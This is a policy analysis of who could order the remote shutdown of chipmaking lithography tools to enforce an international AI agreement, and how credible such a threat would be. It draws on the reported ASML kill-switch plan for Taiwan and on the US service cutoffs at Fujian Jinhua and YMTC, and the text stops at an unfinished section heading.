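# Who Would Authorize the Remote Disablement of Lithography Tools, and Whether the Threat Is Credible

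## What a remote shutdown order is and what makes a threat believable

Remote disablement of a lithography tool means that its manufacturer stops it from working, from a distance, after a customer has bought and installed it. Lithography tools print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Very few companies make them, and no factory can produce advanced AI chips without them, so people who design international agreements to limit AI have taken an interest in them. If a state left such an agreement and used its factories to make forbidden chips, the toolmakers might be able to halt production without a military strike. There is no public record of any company or government remotely disabling a lithography tool.

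The easier question is probably whether a halt is physically possible. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider a halt to new AI chip production feasible because so few factories and suppliers exist, but they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. A shutdown order would face all three, because someone owns the machines, the vendor has a business to protect, and at least one government would have to permit or compel the shutdown.

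### The machines and where they stand

A lithography tool projects the image of a circuit onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The factory then etches the pattern, adds material and sends the wafer back for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so every wafer passes through the lithography tools repeatedly over several weeks. A factory that loses these tools cannot finish most of the wafers it has already started.

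Advanced lithography tools are either deep ultraviolet (DUV) or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. DUV machines are the older type, and ASML of the Netherlands sells them, as do Nikon and Canon of Japan. EUV machines use light of a much shorter wavelength to print the finest patterns, and only ASML makes them. A Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2024) said an EUV machine is about the size of a city bus, costs more than 200 million euros and needs regular servicing and updates. The servicing matters because the tolerances are tight. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that small deviations in alignment, temperature, vibration or cleanliness reduce the share of working chips and can spoil the whole process.

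Most EUV machines are in the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, according to heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan*. Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Intel in the United States and Ireland run others. ASML has sold none to China. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody had published evidence by late July, when Gilli and colleagues wrote. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has instead made seven-nanometre chips on DUV machines by printing several patterns in turn on the same wafer. That method costs more, produces more defects and becomes less competitive at five nanometres and below.

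The machines at issue therefore depend on which state withdraws. For a state with TSMC-style factories, they are EUV tools from one vendor. For China, they would be DUV tools, some of them Japanese, whereas ASML's reported shutdown capability covers its EUV line. An argument that works for Taiwan's factories may not apply to China, the country people most often have in mind.

### Four ways to cut off a chip factory

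News reports and policy papers tend to run four different acts together. The times below are rough estimates.

| Act | Effect on an installed tool | Speed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new exports | None | Years, as the factory fails to expand or replace old tools | Yes: the government grants the licence |
| Withdrawing service | Faults accumulate and the tool degrades | Weeks to many months, depending on spare parts and local skill | Mostly: engineers can return, but a neglected tool may need long repairs |
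| Sending a disabling command | The tool stops | Minutes to hours, if the command gets through | Yes for a software lock; no if the command damages hardware |
| Letting a periodic authorization lapse | The tool stops when the current period ends | At most one period | Yes: the vendor issues a new authorization |

Only the last two are remote disablement. Refusing exports is the most familiar of the four and the least useful against a state that already has its machines. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worry that a country could join, build up a supply chain and then leave. They reason that AI chips wear out or fall behind within a few years, while a chipmaking machine goes on producing chips for many. The draft therefore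 allows members to transfer such equipment to each other only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus, after weighing the risk that the buyer will withdraw.

Withdrawing service does affect installed tools. The trade outlet Evertiq, in *ASML: we can disable our machines remotely*, pointed out that EUV machines need many technicians and would stop working without them, so a special switch might be unnecessary. The attraction of this slower route is political. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, observed that landlords seldom evict tenants by force when they can turn off the water and wait. His historical example is from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied wishes. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it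 left. It left, and nobody could call the cutoff an attack. Unlike the French army, however, a chip factory would spend the wait making products that would make the withheld support irrelevant.

A remote command and a lapse in approval can look identical from the factory floor, since both stop the machine. Somebody must decide to send a command, and an owner who expects one can try to disconnect the machine first. Disconnecting does not help if the machine needs continued approval to run, because it stops when no approval arrives. The developed proposals of this second kind concern AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a deadman's switch made of thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which stops a piece of essential logic when approval stops. Scher and colleagues mention a licensing scheme in which several states must approve each chip's continued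 operation. No vendor has publicly described a lithography tool that works this way. A vendor would have to build the feature in, and customers would have to accept it.

### Notice, then breakout

An agreement on AI would probably let its members leave. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During that time it must surrender its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them under supervision. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends only 4 months' notice, which he derives from the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. That is short by diplomatic standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

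A state that obeyed the draft's rules would have no tools left to disable. The problem is a state that gives notice of withdrawal but keeps its machines and uses factories it had declared to the treaty's inspectors to make AI chips outside the agreement. Those chips would be a step toward what Scher and colleagues call "breakout", an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene. Disabling a lithography tool does not affect chips that have already left the factory, so the state's stockpile grows with each week of delay. The draft would let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production, partly so that no member has a large surplus of capacity when it leaves.

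Both papers cite the precedent of North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Finke adds that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate. A similar dispute over an AI agreement would make the legal basis for a shutdown unclear, because governments could disagree on whether the treaty still bound the target. Finke assumes in his analysis that members cannot halt one another's AI development, which leaves reputation as their main reason to comply. A believable shutdown threat would give them a material reason as well.

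### What makes a threat believable

A threat is credible when its target believes that the other side would carry it out and that it would work. For remote disablement, this requires that somebody can stop the tools, that somebody has the legal authority to order it or do it, that those people are willing to accept the consequences, and that the target believes its tools will keep running if it complies. None of these conditions is a plain yes or no, so a withdrawing state would in effect estimate a probability for each.

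Outsiders can check capability more easily than the other conditions, at least after a shutdown. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite imagery and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm that a chip factory has stopped. But capability alone does not make a threat believable. Schelling borrows a character from Joseph Conrad, a chemist whom the London police leave alone because he carries explosives and a detonator. The chemist explains that the police's belief that he would use the bomb protects him, rather than the bomb itself.

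Schelling says little about legal authority because he wrote about governments that command their own forces. Here, a private company with contracts to honour controls the shutdown, and the government that wants it may not be the one whose law the company must follow. A threat that would take months of legal work to carry out is weak even if everyone involved is sincere.

Willingness to carry out the threat is the difficult requirement. If the threat succeeds, no machine stops and nobody suffers any losses. As Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, "Successful threats are those that do not have to be carried out." If the threat fails, the breakout it was supposed to prevent has already begun. Shutting down the machines would then lose the vendor a customer and alarm its others, and might provoke retaliation against its home government. It might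 also cut off chips for phones and cars. Officials who were sincere when they made the threat might therefore decide to negotiate instead, and the withdrawing state can work this out a year in advance.

Two things soften this. First, *Credible Commitments* argues that a threat need not hurt its target more than it hurts the side that executes it. Schelling's example is a pedestrian who stops a truck by stepping into the road. Second, and more important for chip factories, disabling a lithography tool stops production, whereas Schelling noted that nuclear retaliation would do nothing to stop the attack that provoked it. The threatening side therefore still has a practical reason to go ahead after deterrence has failed, which makes the threat easier to believe than a threat of pure punishment.

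Schelling's remedy for doubtful willingness is commitment, which means visibly giving up the option to back down in advance. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy, more convincingly than any speech could, that it will not retreat. Schelling thought deterrence usually fails because someone finds an option that the threatening government neglected to close off. A shutdown that depends on a command leaves many such options, since any one of several officials or executives can hesitate, and the target will expect them to find a way to give it what Schelling's children called "one more chance". An authorization that expires unless renewed is closer to a burned bridge. If the treaty also forbade renewal after notice of withdrawal, backing down would require a deliberate breach.

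That kind of automatic trigger also has drawbacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that concentrated power to disable chips remotely would give its holders geopolitical leverage that many states would refuse to accept. One answer is to require agreement among several independent jurisdictions, but nobody has worked out the details. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that malicious actors could take over a disabling mechanism and use it. Both concerns apply to lithography tools. Each additional jurisdiction with a veto makes abuse less likely but also makes the threat less believable, and it is doubtful that any design avoids this tradeoff.

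Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from starting, from compellence, which makes someone act or stop. To deter, one can make a threat and wait. To compel, one usually has to hurt the other side until it gives in, and must be able to lift the pressure, or the target gains nothing by giving in. A shutdown threat is deterrence during the notice period and closer to compellence once the forbidden chips are in production, when a reversible lock becomes more useful than a command that wrecks the machine.

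People forget that a threat also requires assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. A state that expects to lose its tools anyway, perhaps over an unrelated trade quarrel, has reason to hoard spare parts, cut network connections and pay for domestic replacements now. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives assurance only to states that stay in the agreement. Any state that withdraws loses its equipment, even if it has no plan to make forbidden chips. That may be the right policy, but it means that a government that has decided to leave for other reasons gains little by not making them.

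### Who would have to act

The decision chain is the set of bodies whose consent or action a shutdown needs:

- The vendor, which has the technical means and the customer relationship: ASML, or Nikon and Canon for some DUV tools.
- The vendor's home government, which controls exports and might forbid a shutdown as well as order one: the Netherlands or Japan.
- The United States, which claims authority over some foreign-made equipment because American technology went into it.
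- A treaty body, which would declare that a breach has occurred. None exists yet for AI.

The first three already appear together in the reporting on Taiwan. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) reports that American officials raised the concern and ASML assured the Dutch that it could disable the machines. There is no lithography shutdown to examine, so the evidence has to come from cases in which governments or companies cut off other equipment and services, or planned to. The useful facts in each case are who made the decision, how long it took, who paid for it, and what the target did next.

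## The shutdown plan reported for chip machines in Taiwan

On 21 May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC both have ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invades. Most of what people now say about switching off lithography tools comes from this story. The South African news site TechCentral carried the full text, and later accounts have added to its details.

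Every claim about disablement in the story comes from anonymous sources. Two said American officials had privately raised the prospect of an attack on Taiwan with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, and that ASML had assured officials it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks. The sources' only explanation of the mechanism was that ASML can force a shutoff as part of the machines' regular servicing and updates. The reporters wrote that the shutoff applies to ASML's EUV line and did not address whether ASML can also disable DUV machines.

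The reporters write in their opening sentence that TSMC can also disable the machines, but they never describe how. Perhaps TSMC's engineers would do it themselves. ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, under which the customer does part of the routine maintenance and can access the machine's own system. TSMC has this kind of access.

Some retellings claim more than Bloomberg reported. Jared McKinney, who teaches international security at the US Air War College, wrote in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024) that the Dutch government had practised using the switch. Bloomberg reported simulations of an invasion, which may or may not have included a shutdown. An article on the Dutch technology site IO+, *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML's boardroom* (2024), places the machines in China, but ASML says it has never shipped one there.

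### What ASML and TSMC have said on record

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment to Bloomberg on the reported shutdown plan, and the White House, the Pentagon and the US Commerce Department did not reply. ASML also declined to discuss a kill switch for The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024), confirming only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

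ASML's silence is probably weak evidence that the story is broadly right. When Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that US officials suspected an EUV machine had reached China, ASML sent Reuters a flat denial the same day (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China after report*). It could have denied having a kill switch just as flatly, and some of its customers would have welcomed that. But the story also suited the governments involved, so ASML had little to gain by denying it. Frans-Paul van der Putten, a China analyst at the Clingendael Institute, told IO+ that the United States wanted as many guarantees as possible, while the Netherlands and Taiwan wanted to present the chip supply chain as safe.

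Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate because they depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States. The Register dates the interview to 2022. Liu was describing dependence on suppliers, which does not require a remote off switch.

Industry analysts Andrew Buss, of the research firm IDC, and Richard Gordon, formerly of Gartner, made much the same point to The Register. Gordon added that ASML regularly updates its software remotely and could shut the machines down that way. He also said that Chinese engineers could take apart and copy even a disabled machine.

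Nobody has publicly explained whether the shutoff is a dedicated function or an ordinary software update that leaves the machine unable to run. It is also unclear whether ASML could reverse it, how long it would take, and whether a customer could refuse the update. An AI agreement would need answers to all of these questions.

### Who would give the order

Bloomberg's sources said that ASML can disable the machines, but did not say who would make that decision. ASML might act alone, at TSMC's request, or on instructions from the Dutch government, which controls export licences. Taiwan's government might claim the decision because the factories are on its territory. The United States, which first raised the issue, might also be involved. Buss speculated that Washington may have allowed the export of sensitive American technology in the machines only on condition that they had a kill switch.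 That would give the United States a formal role, but no such licence condition has become public.

The best clue to ASML's attitude is its answer to a question about exports. In October 2025 the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked the company about sales of parts to Chinese firms with defence ties. ASML replied in November that suppliers cannot judge for themselves whether a Chinese chipmaker belongs under export controls, and that national security is the responsibility of governments. Because the answer concerned exports, it is limited evidence of what ASML would do about a shutdown. Still, a company that will not decide by itself who may receive spare parts seems unlikely to decide by itself to stop a customer's factory. It would presumably want a written order from a government whose law binds it.

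The Dutch government is unlikely to clear this up. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that the cabinet does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other countries, and that the Dutch authorities make their own enforcement decisions under Dutch law. If there is an agreed procedure for Taiwan, outsiders will probably not learn of it before someone uses it.

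### What ASML's monitoring proves

Two years after the Taiwan story, Bloomberg's *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*, published on 19 June 2026, reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders that one of the company's EUV machines might be in China. After a meeting with him in April, ASML began circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China." The company counted 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. It wrote that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity," and that customers cannot move a machine without its help.

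The physical argument against a secret transfer is strong. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and that ASML considers it close to impossible to move one unnoticed. But senior US officials told Bloomberg that they had evidence of shipments to China of components and of special equipment for transporting EUV machines. ASML denied this too, and the officials would not show their evidence. In July, The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that people briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had gone to China, though some thought related parts could have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers. The Dutch government was not investigating.

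If the claim about connectivity is accurate, ASML receives data from its EUV machines as they run and would notice if a customer unplugged one. This would be useful for a shutdown because a state preparing to leave an AI agreement could not quietly take its EUV tools offline, and an unexplained loss of contact with many machines at once would be a good early warning.

Monitoring the machines only requires data to leave the factory, so it doesn't show that ASML can stop them. To do that, ASML would have to send in a command that the machine executes. The remote software updates that Gordon described are better evidence that commands can enter the factory. Bloomberg quoted ASML's claim that it can detect a lost connection, but that doesn't establish whether a disconnected machine keeps running. If it does, ASML would know that the owner had disconnected it but could then only withhold parts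 and engineers.

Bloomberg's account of the document mentions detection but not a kill switch. I think this is only weak evidence that ASML lacks one. Washington would worry less about a missing machine that ASML could turn off, which gave ASML a reason to mention the function. But a smuggler would keep the machine off the network, where ASML couldn't disable it remotely, and customers such as TSMC and Samsung might object to ASML advertising the function.

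The dispute also exposed a weakness in vendor monitoring. ASML holds the data, has a commercial interest in what they show, and could not settle the matter even with a friendly government. Online monitoring presumably reveals little about the 26 decommissioned machines, which no longer run, and nothing about loose components. An AI agreement that relied on ASML's word about which tools were running would face similar doubts, probably from less friendly governments.

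### The proposal to destroy TSMC's factories

Before anyone reported a remote switch, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed a cruder version of the same threat. In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, they argued that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg could stay whole beneath a broken nest.

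McKinney and Harris believed that China increasingly doubts America would fight for Taiwan, or would win, so a threat to defeat the invasion is losing force. They wanted to replace it with a threat to make victory damaging for China. China made only 6 percent of the semiconductors it used in 2020. If TSMC stopped production, Chinese high-tech industry would come to a halt in the middle of a war, and the damage would last for years afterward. McKinney and Harris thought this would frighten the Communist Party because it stakes its legitimacy on economic growth. They cited the precedent of Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

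Taiwan's leaders might not carry out the plan. Once an invasion is under way, destroying the country's most valuable industry may not stop it, and the leaders may hope to keep something for afterwards. McKinney and Harris wrote that deterrence fails if China suspects the leaders would not follow through. They suggested an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was confirmed, public statements by Taiwan's leaders that they would never let the factories fall into enemy hands, and American plans to evacuate the engineers. McKinney later said that the idea was partly inspired by Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which Earth holds off an invader by threatening to reveal both worlds' locations to the rest of the universe, which would destroy both.

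McKinney and Harris describe the automatic mechanism in a single sentence, without addressing the hardest question, which is how someone would confirm an invasion. That would be easy if troops were landing on the beaches, but much harder if China blockaded the island or seized a small outlying one. Whoever confirms the invasion in effect gives the order, so the mechanism narrows the decision but doesn't remove it. There might also be very little time. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told McKinney and Harris that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours. This is hearsay, but on anything like that schedule, a procedure that needed agreement in Taipei, The Hague and Washington could finish too late.

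The proposal drew hostile replies, many of which McKinney collected in 2024. He was defending his own idea, and he attributes some of the opposition to a Chinese disinformation campaign that left out the condition of an invasion and claimed the United States simply planned to blow up TSMC. The serious objections were about cost and necessity:

- Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, said that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. McKinney answered that an invasion would already have done enormous damage, and that the United States would hardly want to go on buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan.
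- Others, including Taiwan's security chief, considered destruction unnecessary because China could not run the factories without foreign suppliers. McKinney thought this amounted to an invitation to take TSMC. Given time, he argued, Chinese engineers would find a solution that was good enough, as they had with DUV machines.
- The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objected that Taiwan's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and preferred an embargo on chip sales to China.

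I find McKinney's answer to Flournoy convincing for an invasion. The second objection is harder to judge because it depends on how fast the machines fail. Bloomberg wrote "quickly", which could mean days or months.

Taiwan and the United States are close partners facing a common enemy, but there was no agreement between them on who should decide whether to destroy TSMC. Senior Taiwanese officials denounced the supposed American plan to bomb it. Elbridge Colby, later nominated as US under secretary of defense for policy, considered its destruction imperative and did not want to leave it to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*.

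McKinney welcomed the reported remote switch as a cleaner way to get the same result. ASML could stop many machines at nearly the same time, with less risk of triggering the mechanism accidentally. He also thought that involving ASML and the Dutch made the threat more credible. People in the Netherlands would not be deciding under bombardment, but they would also have less at stake than the Taiwanese, so their involvement could make the threat either more or less credible.

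McKinney also found that the command to the EUV machines might never arrive if China cut Taiwan's internet cables before invading. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese ships have already cut the two that run to its outlying island of Matsu, supposedly by accident. He recommended satellite links that are hard to jam.

### How a treaty case would differ

The Taiwan plan is the closest thing to a precedent for disabling the tools of a state that leaves an AI agreement, but most of the circumstances that make the plan plausible would be missing in that case.

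| | China invades Taiwan | A state leaves an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The tools' owner | TSMC, which appears willing to see them stopped | A company that objects, probably with its government's support |
| The target | An invader with no claim to the tools | The owner and its government |
| Political situation | War has begun | Possibly peace, and the withdrawal may be lawful |
| Factory staff | Could help disable the tools, or flee | Would work to keep them running |
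| Network connection | The invader may cut it | The owner can cut it at any time |
| Vendor's support | War probably interrupts it | Continues until someone stops it |
| Loss of chips | The invasion may cause it anyway | The shutdown causes it |

The owner's consent matters most. If TSMC wants its machines stopped, ASML breaks no promise to its customer and has little reason to fear being sued. TSMC's engineers can also disable the machines by hand if the remote command fails. In a treaty case, ASML would be stopping machines that a customer had paid for and wanted to use, and the engineers who know the machines best after ASML's own would be trying to undo the shutdown. The joint service contracts that give TSMC access to its machines' systems would then work against the side making the threat.

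A shutdown is also easier to justify politically in a war. A government that orders one after an invasion is responding to an attack that everyone can see, whereas after a withdrawal it may have to argue that a state making chips in its own factories, with machines it bought legally, has done something that justifies stopping them. Flournoy's objection about the cost to the world economy is much stronger after a withdrawal, because one can't reply, as in Taiwan, that an invasion had probably ruined chip production already. If a peaceful country's factories were shut down, everyone who lost their supply of chips would know to blame the government that ordered it.

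A withdrawing state would also have more time than an invader, which needs surprise and would have days at most to protect the machines. The withdrawing state could use the 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues to collect spare parts, train its staff and test whether the tools run offline. It could also disconnect the tools without using ships to cut cables, because the connection runs through its own building.

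The tools' dependence on ASML's maintenance is the part of the Taiwan scenario that best applies in peacetime. In an invasion, the fighting would cut off maintenance supplies, but in peacetime someone would have to order ASML to stop sending them. Withholding supplies therefore raises the same legal and political problem as a remote shutdown.

All of this assumes the state has EUV machines, but China is not known to have any. McKinney argued that the more technology a government withholds through export controls in peacetime, the less it can threaten to take away later.

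A threat against China would have to work on DUV machines. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories, and Huawei's AI chips depend on this older equipment. Nobody has said publicly whether ASML can disable these machines remotely. ASML does provide software updates, spare parts and maintenance for them, all of which would end under the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress. Critics of the bill warn that Chinese chipmakers could respond by taking the machines apart, modifying them and copying them. On present evidence, the realistic threat against China is to withdraw service, which would take effect more slowly than a remote shutdown.

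## US orders that ended tool support for Fujian Jinhua and YMTC

Withdrawing service has precedents, unlike remote disablement. The United States has twice caused toolmakers to pull their engineers from a Chinese memory-chip factory, at Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in 2022. Washington acted alone both times, and engineers began leaving within about a week. Jinhua has made little progress since, but YMTC is now one of the world's largest makers of flash memory.

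### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Jinhua, a state-backed company in the southeastern city of Jinjiang, wanted to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. By October 2018 it had a $6 billion plant, about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, against a target of 60,000. Engineers from ASML and the American toolmaker KLA-Tencor worked on the factory floor and advised Jinhua's staff on their machines, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018).

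The American memory maker Micron had accused Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner, UMC, of stealing its designs. On 29 October the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that nobody may supply with American goods or technology without a licence. The department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) argued that Jinhua's new capacity, probably built on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers.

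Applied Materials' staff left the same day. KLA-Tencor and Lam Research recalled their engineers, and ASML pulled out within days, abandoning work on a second line. Many of Jinhua's employees learned of the departures only afterwards. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October. According to a Financial Times report carried by BusinessDay, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua later went home.

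The same report, which Tom's Hardware's *Fujian Jinhua Reportedly Stopping Production Months After US Killed Exports* (2018) dates to 30 January 2019, said Jinhua would have to stop production by March, about five months after the order. The reason was that Jinhua was running out of imported materials, and nobody reported that its machines had failed. The case therefore gives little evidence of how long a lithography tool lasts without its vendor's engineers, but it suggests that a factory can run out of supplies before its tools break down.

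ASML's departure is the most interesting part for an AI agreement because a Dutch company left a customer's factory within days of an American decision. Bloomberg's account mentions no order from the Dutch government. Jinhua's listing covered only items already subject to American export rules, which cover some foreign-made goods with enough American content. Perhaps ASML's lawyers concluded that its tools or parts met that test, or perhaps they preferred to leave the question unresolved. ASML would not discuss individual customers.

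### YMTC, 2022

YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and data centres. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued broad rules on Chinese chipmaking. One barred "US persons" from supporting advanced factories in China without a licence. The ban covered factories making flash memory with 128 layers or more, and Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that toolmakers had stopped selling YMTC equipment for such chips and servicing the equipment it already had.

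Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported the following week that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam had begun withdrawing staff or were about to. KLA and Lam pulled out dozens of support workers and paused upgrades, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. The companies were still working out what the rules required when they left, and it was not clear which restriction had prompted them, because the department had also just put YMTC on the Unverified List, a separate watchlist.

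ASML likewise told its US employees to stop serving every customer in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered, according to an email from two of its American managers quoted in eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel*. The instruction was broader than the rule, which concerned only advanced factories. It applied to American citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States.

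The rest of ASML continued to operate. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company could still ship less advanced machines to China from Europe, and that ASML expected the American measures to affect only about 5 percent of its order backlog.

The rule also affected YMTC's own employees. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) says that core employees with American citizenship resigned. In December the Commerce Department added YMTC to the Entity List because it might pass goods on to Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. A source at Lam told Yuan of the trade outlet JW Insights that Lam was by then laying off staff in China, mainly people who had worked with two Chinese memory companies.

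YMTC survived these orders and ranked third in the world by NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, with a 14 percent share, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). In April DigiTimes reported that YMTC had finished building a third factory and was installing the equipment, more than half of it from Chinese suppliers. YMTC has worked more closely with Chinese toolmakers since the US added it to the Entity List, so the loss of US support probably helped create the domestic industry that now makes YMTC less vulnerable to further restrictions.

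### Why YMTC survived and Jinhua did not

Jinhua was months away from full production when its suppliers left, and it depended on UMC for its technology and many of its engineers. Jinhua also faced criminal charges, which frightened the Taiwanese staff. YMTC already made chips in volume, and one of Bloomberg's sources expected it to keep some production lines running on stockpiled components.

The other difference is that Jinhua lost support from ASML as well as from American toolmakers. After 2022, American toolmakers could not service advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could and still do, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was still urging the Dutch government to stop such servicing.

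A state that left an AI agreement would presumably have working factories, as YMTC did, and the other members would try to remove every foreign vendor, as happened to Jinhua. Neither case shows how quickly a mature factory fails when it loses its lithography vendor. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the tools would be inoperable within a year. ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese factories would "screech to a halt", because ASML and Tokyo Electron employ local engineers who would stay behind and could work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be a harder problem than staffing.

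### How the American orders work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) most of its authority over exports. BIS usually makes an activity illegal without a licence and then announces that it expects to refuse the licence, rather than ordering a company to leave a factory. The act also exempts BIS from the normal duty to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments, so its orders can take effect quickly.

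The Entity List covers named organizations. To add a company, the committee that runs the list needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company poses a significant risk to American security or foreign policy. It doesn't have to prove that the company has broken any law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) listed Jinhua for a risk of becoming involved in harmful activities. A chip factory in a state that had given notice of leaving an AI agreement would probably meet that standard before it made any forbidden chips.

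**The foreign direct product rule (FDPR)** extends American control to goods made abroad. It covers a product that derives from specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment does, if the seller knows the product is going to a specified destination or user. A Dutch company then needs an American licence to ship the product from the Netherlands to China, even if no American is involved. The rule has several versions for different products and customers. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), which listed YMTC, applied a version of the FDPR to the AI chip company Cambricon but not to YMTC. The MATCH Act would use the FDPR to cover servicing by ASML.

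**The US-persons rule**, section 744.6 of the export regulations, applies to people and companies instead of goods, so it can cover a machine with no American content. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*, US persons include citizens, permanent residents, and companies incorporated in the United States and their foreign branches. US persons may not ship, help to ship or service covered items.

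This rule rests on a power that Congress wrote for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, but its effect is broader. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons and that China's blending of civilian and military industry made it hard to know how the chips would end up being used. An order to enforce an AI agreement would need a similar argument.

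The rule has also become looser for individuals. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* exempts individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, including the Netherlands. An American engineer employed by ASML's Dutch parent company could therefore service a Chinese factory again. The exemption does not cover companies, so the rule still appears to bind ASML's American subsidiaries. The chip provisions apply to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS would have to amend them before using them against Taiwan or South Korea.

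BIS can also notify individual companies by letter that they need a licence for a particular activity or customer. It used such letters in 2026 to halt some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*.

| Instrument | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, by majority vote. An assistant secretary of commerce signed Jinhua's listing | Five days from signature to effect for Jinhua |
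| US-persons rule | BIS, by regulation | Five days in October 2022 |
| FDPR | BIS, by regulation | Two weeks in October 2022 |
| Individual letter | The deputy assistant secretary for export administration, or someone acting at that official's direction | At once. Notice can be oral, with a letter to follow within two working days |

Few people have to agree to an order ending tool support. A single deputy assistant secretary can call an American company and stop it from servicing a factory, although in practice an order this important would surely go to the White House first.

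Under the Export Control Reform Act, a company that wilfully breaks the rules faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in American exports. For ASML that would be far worse than a fine, because its machines contain American components that it cannot easily replace.

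### Whether Washington could order a shutdown

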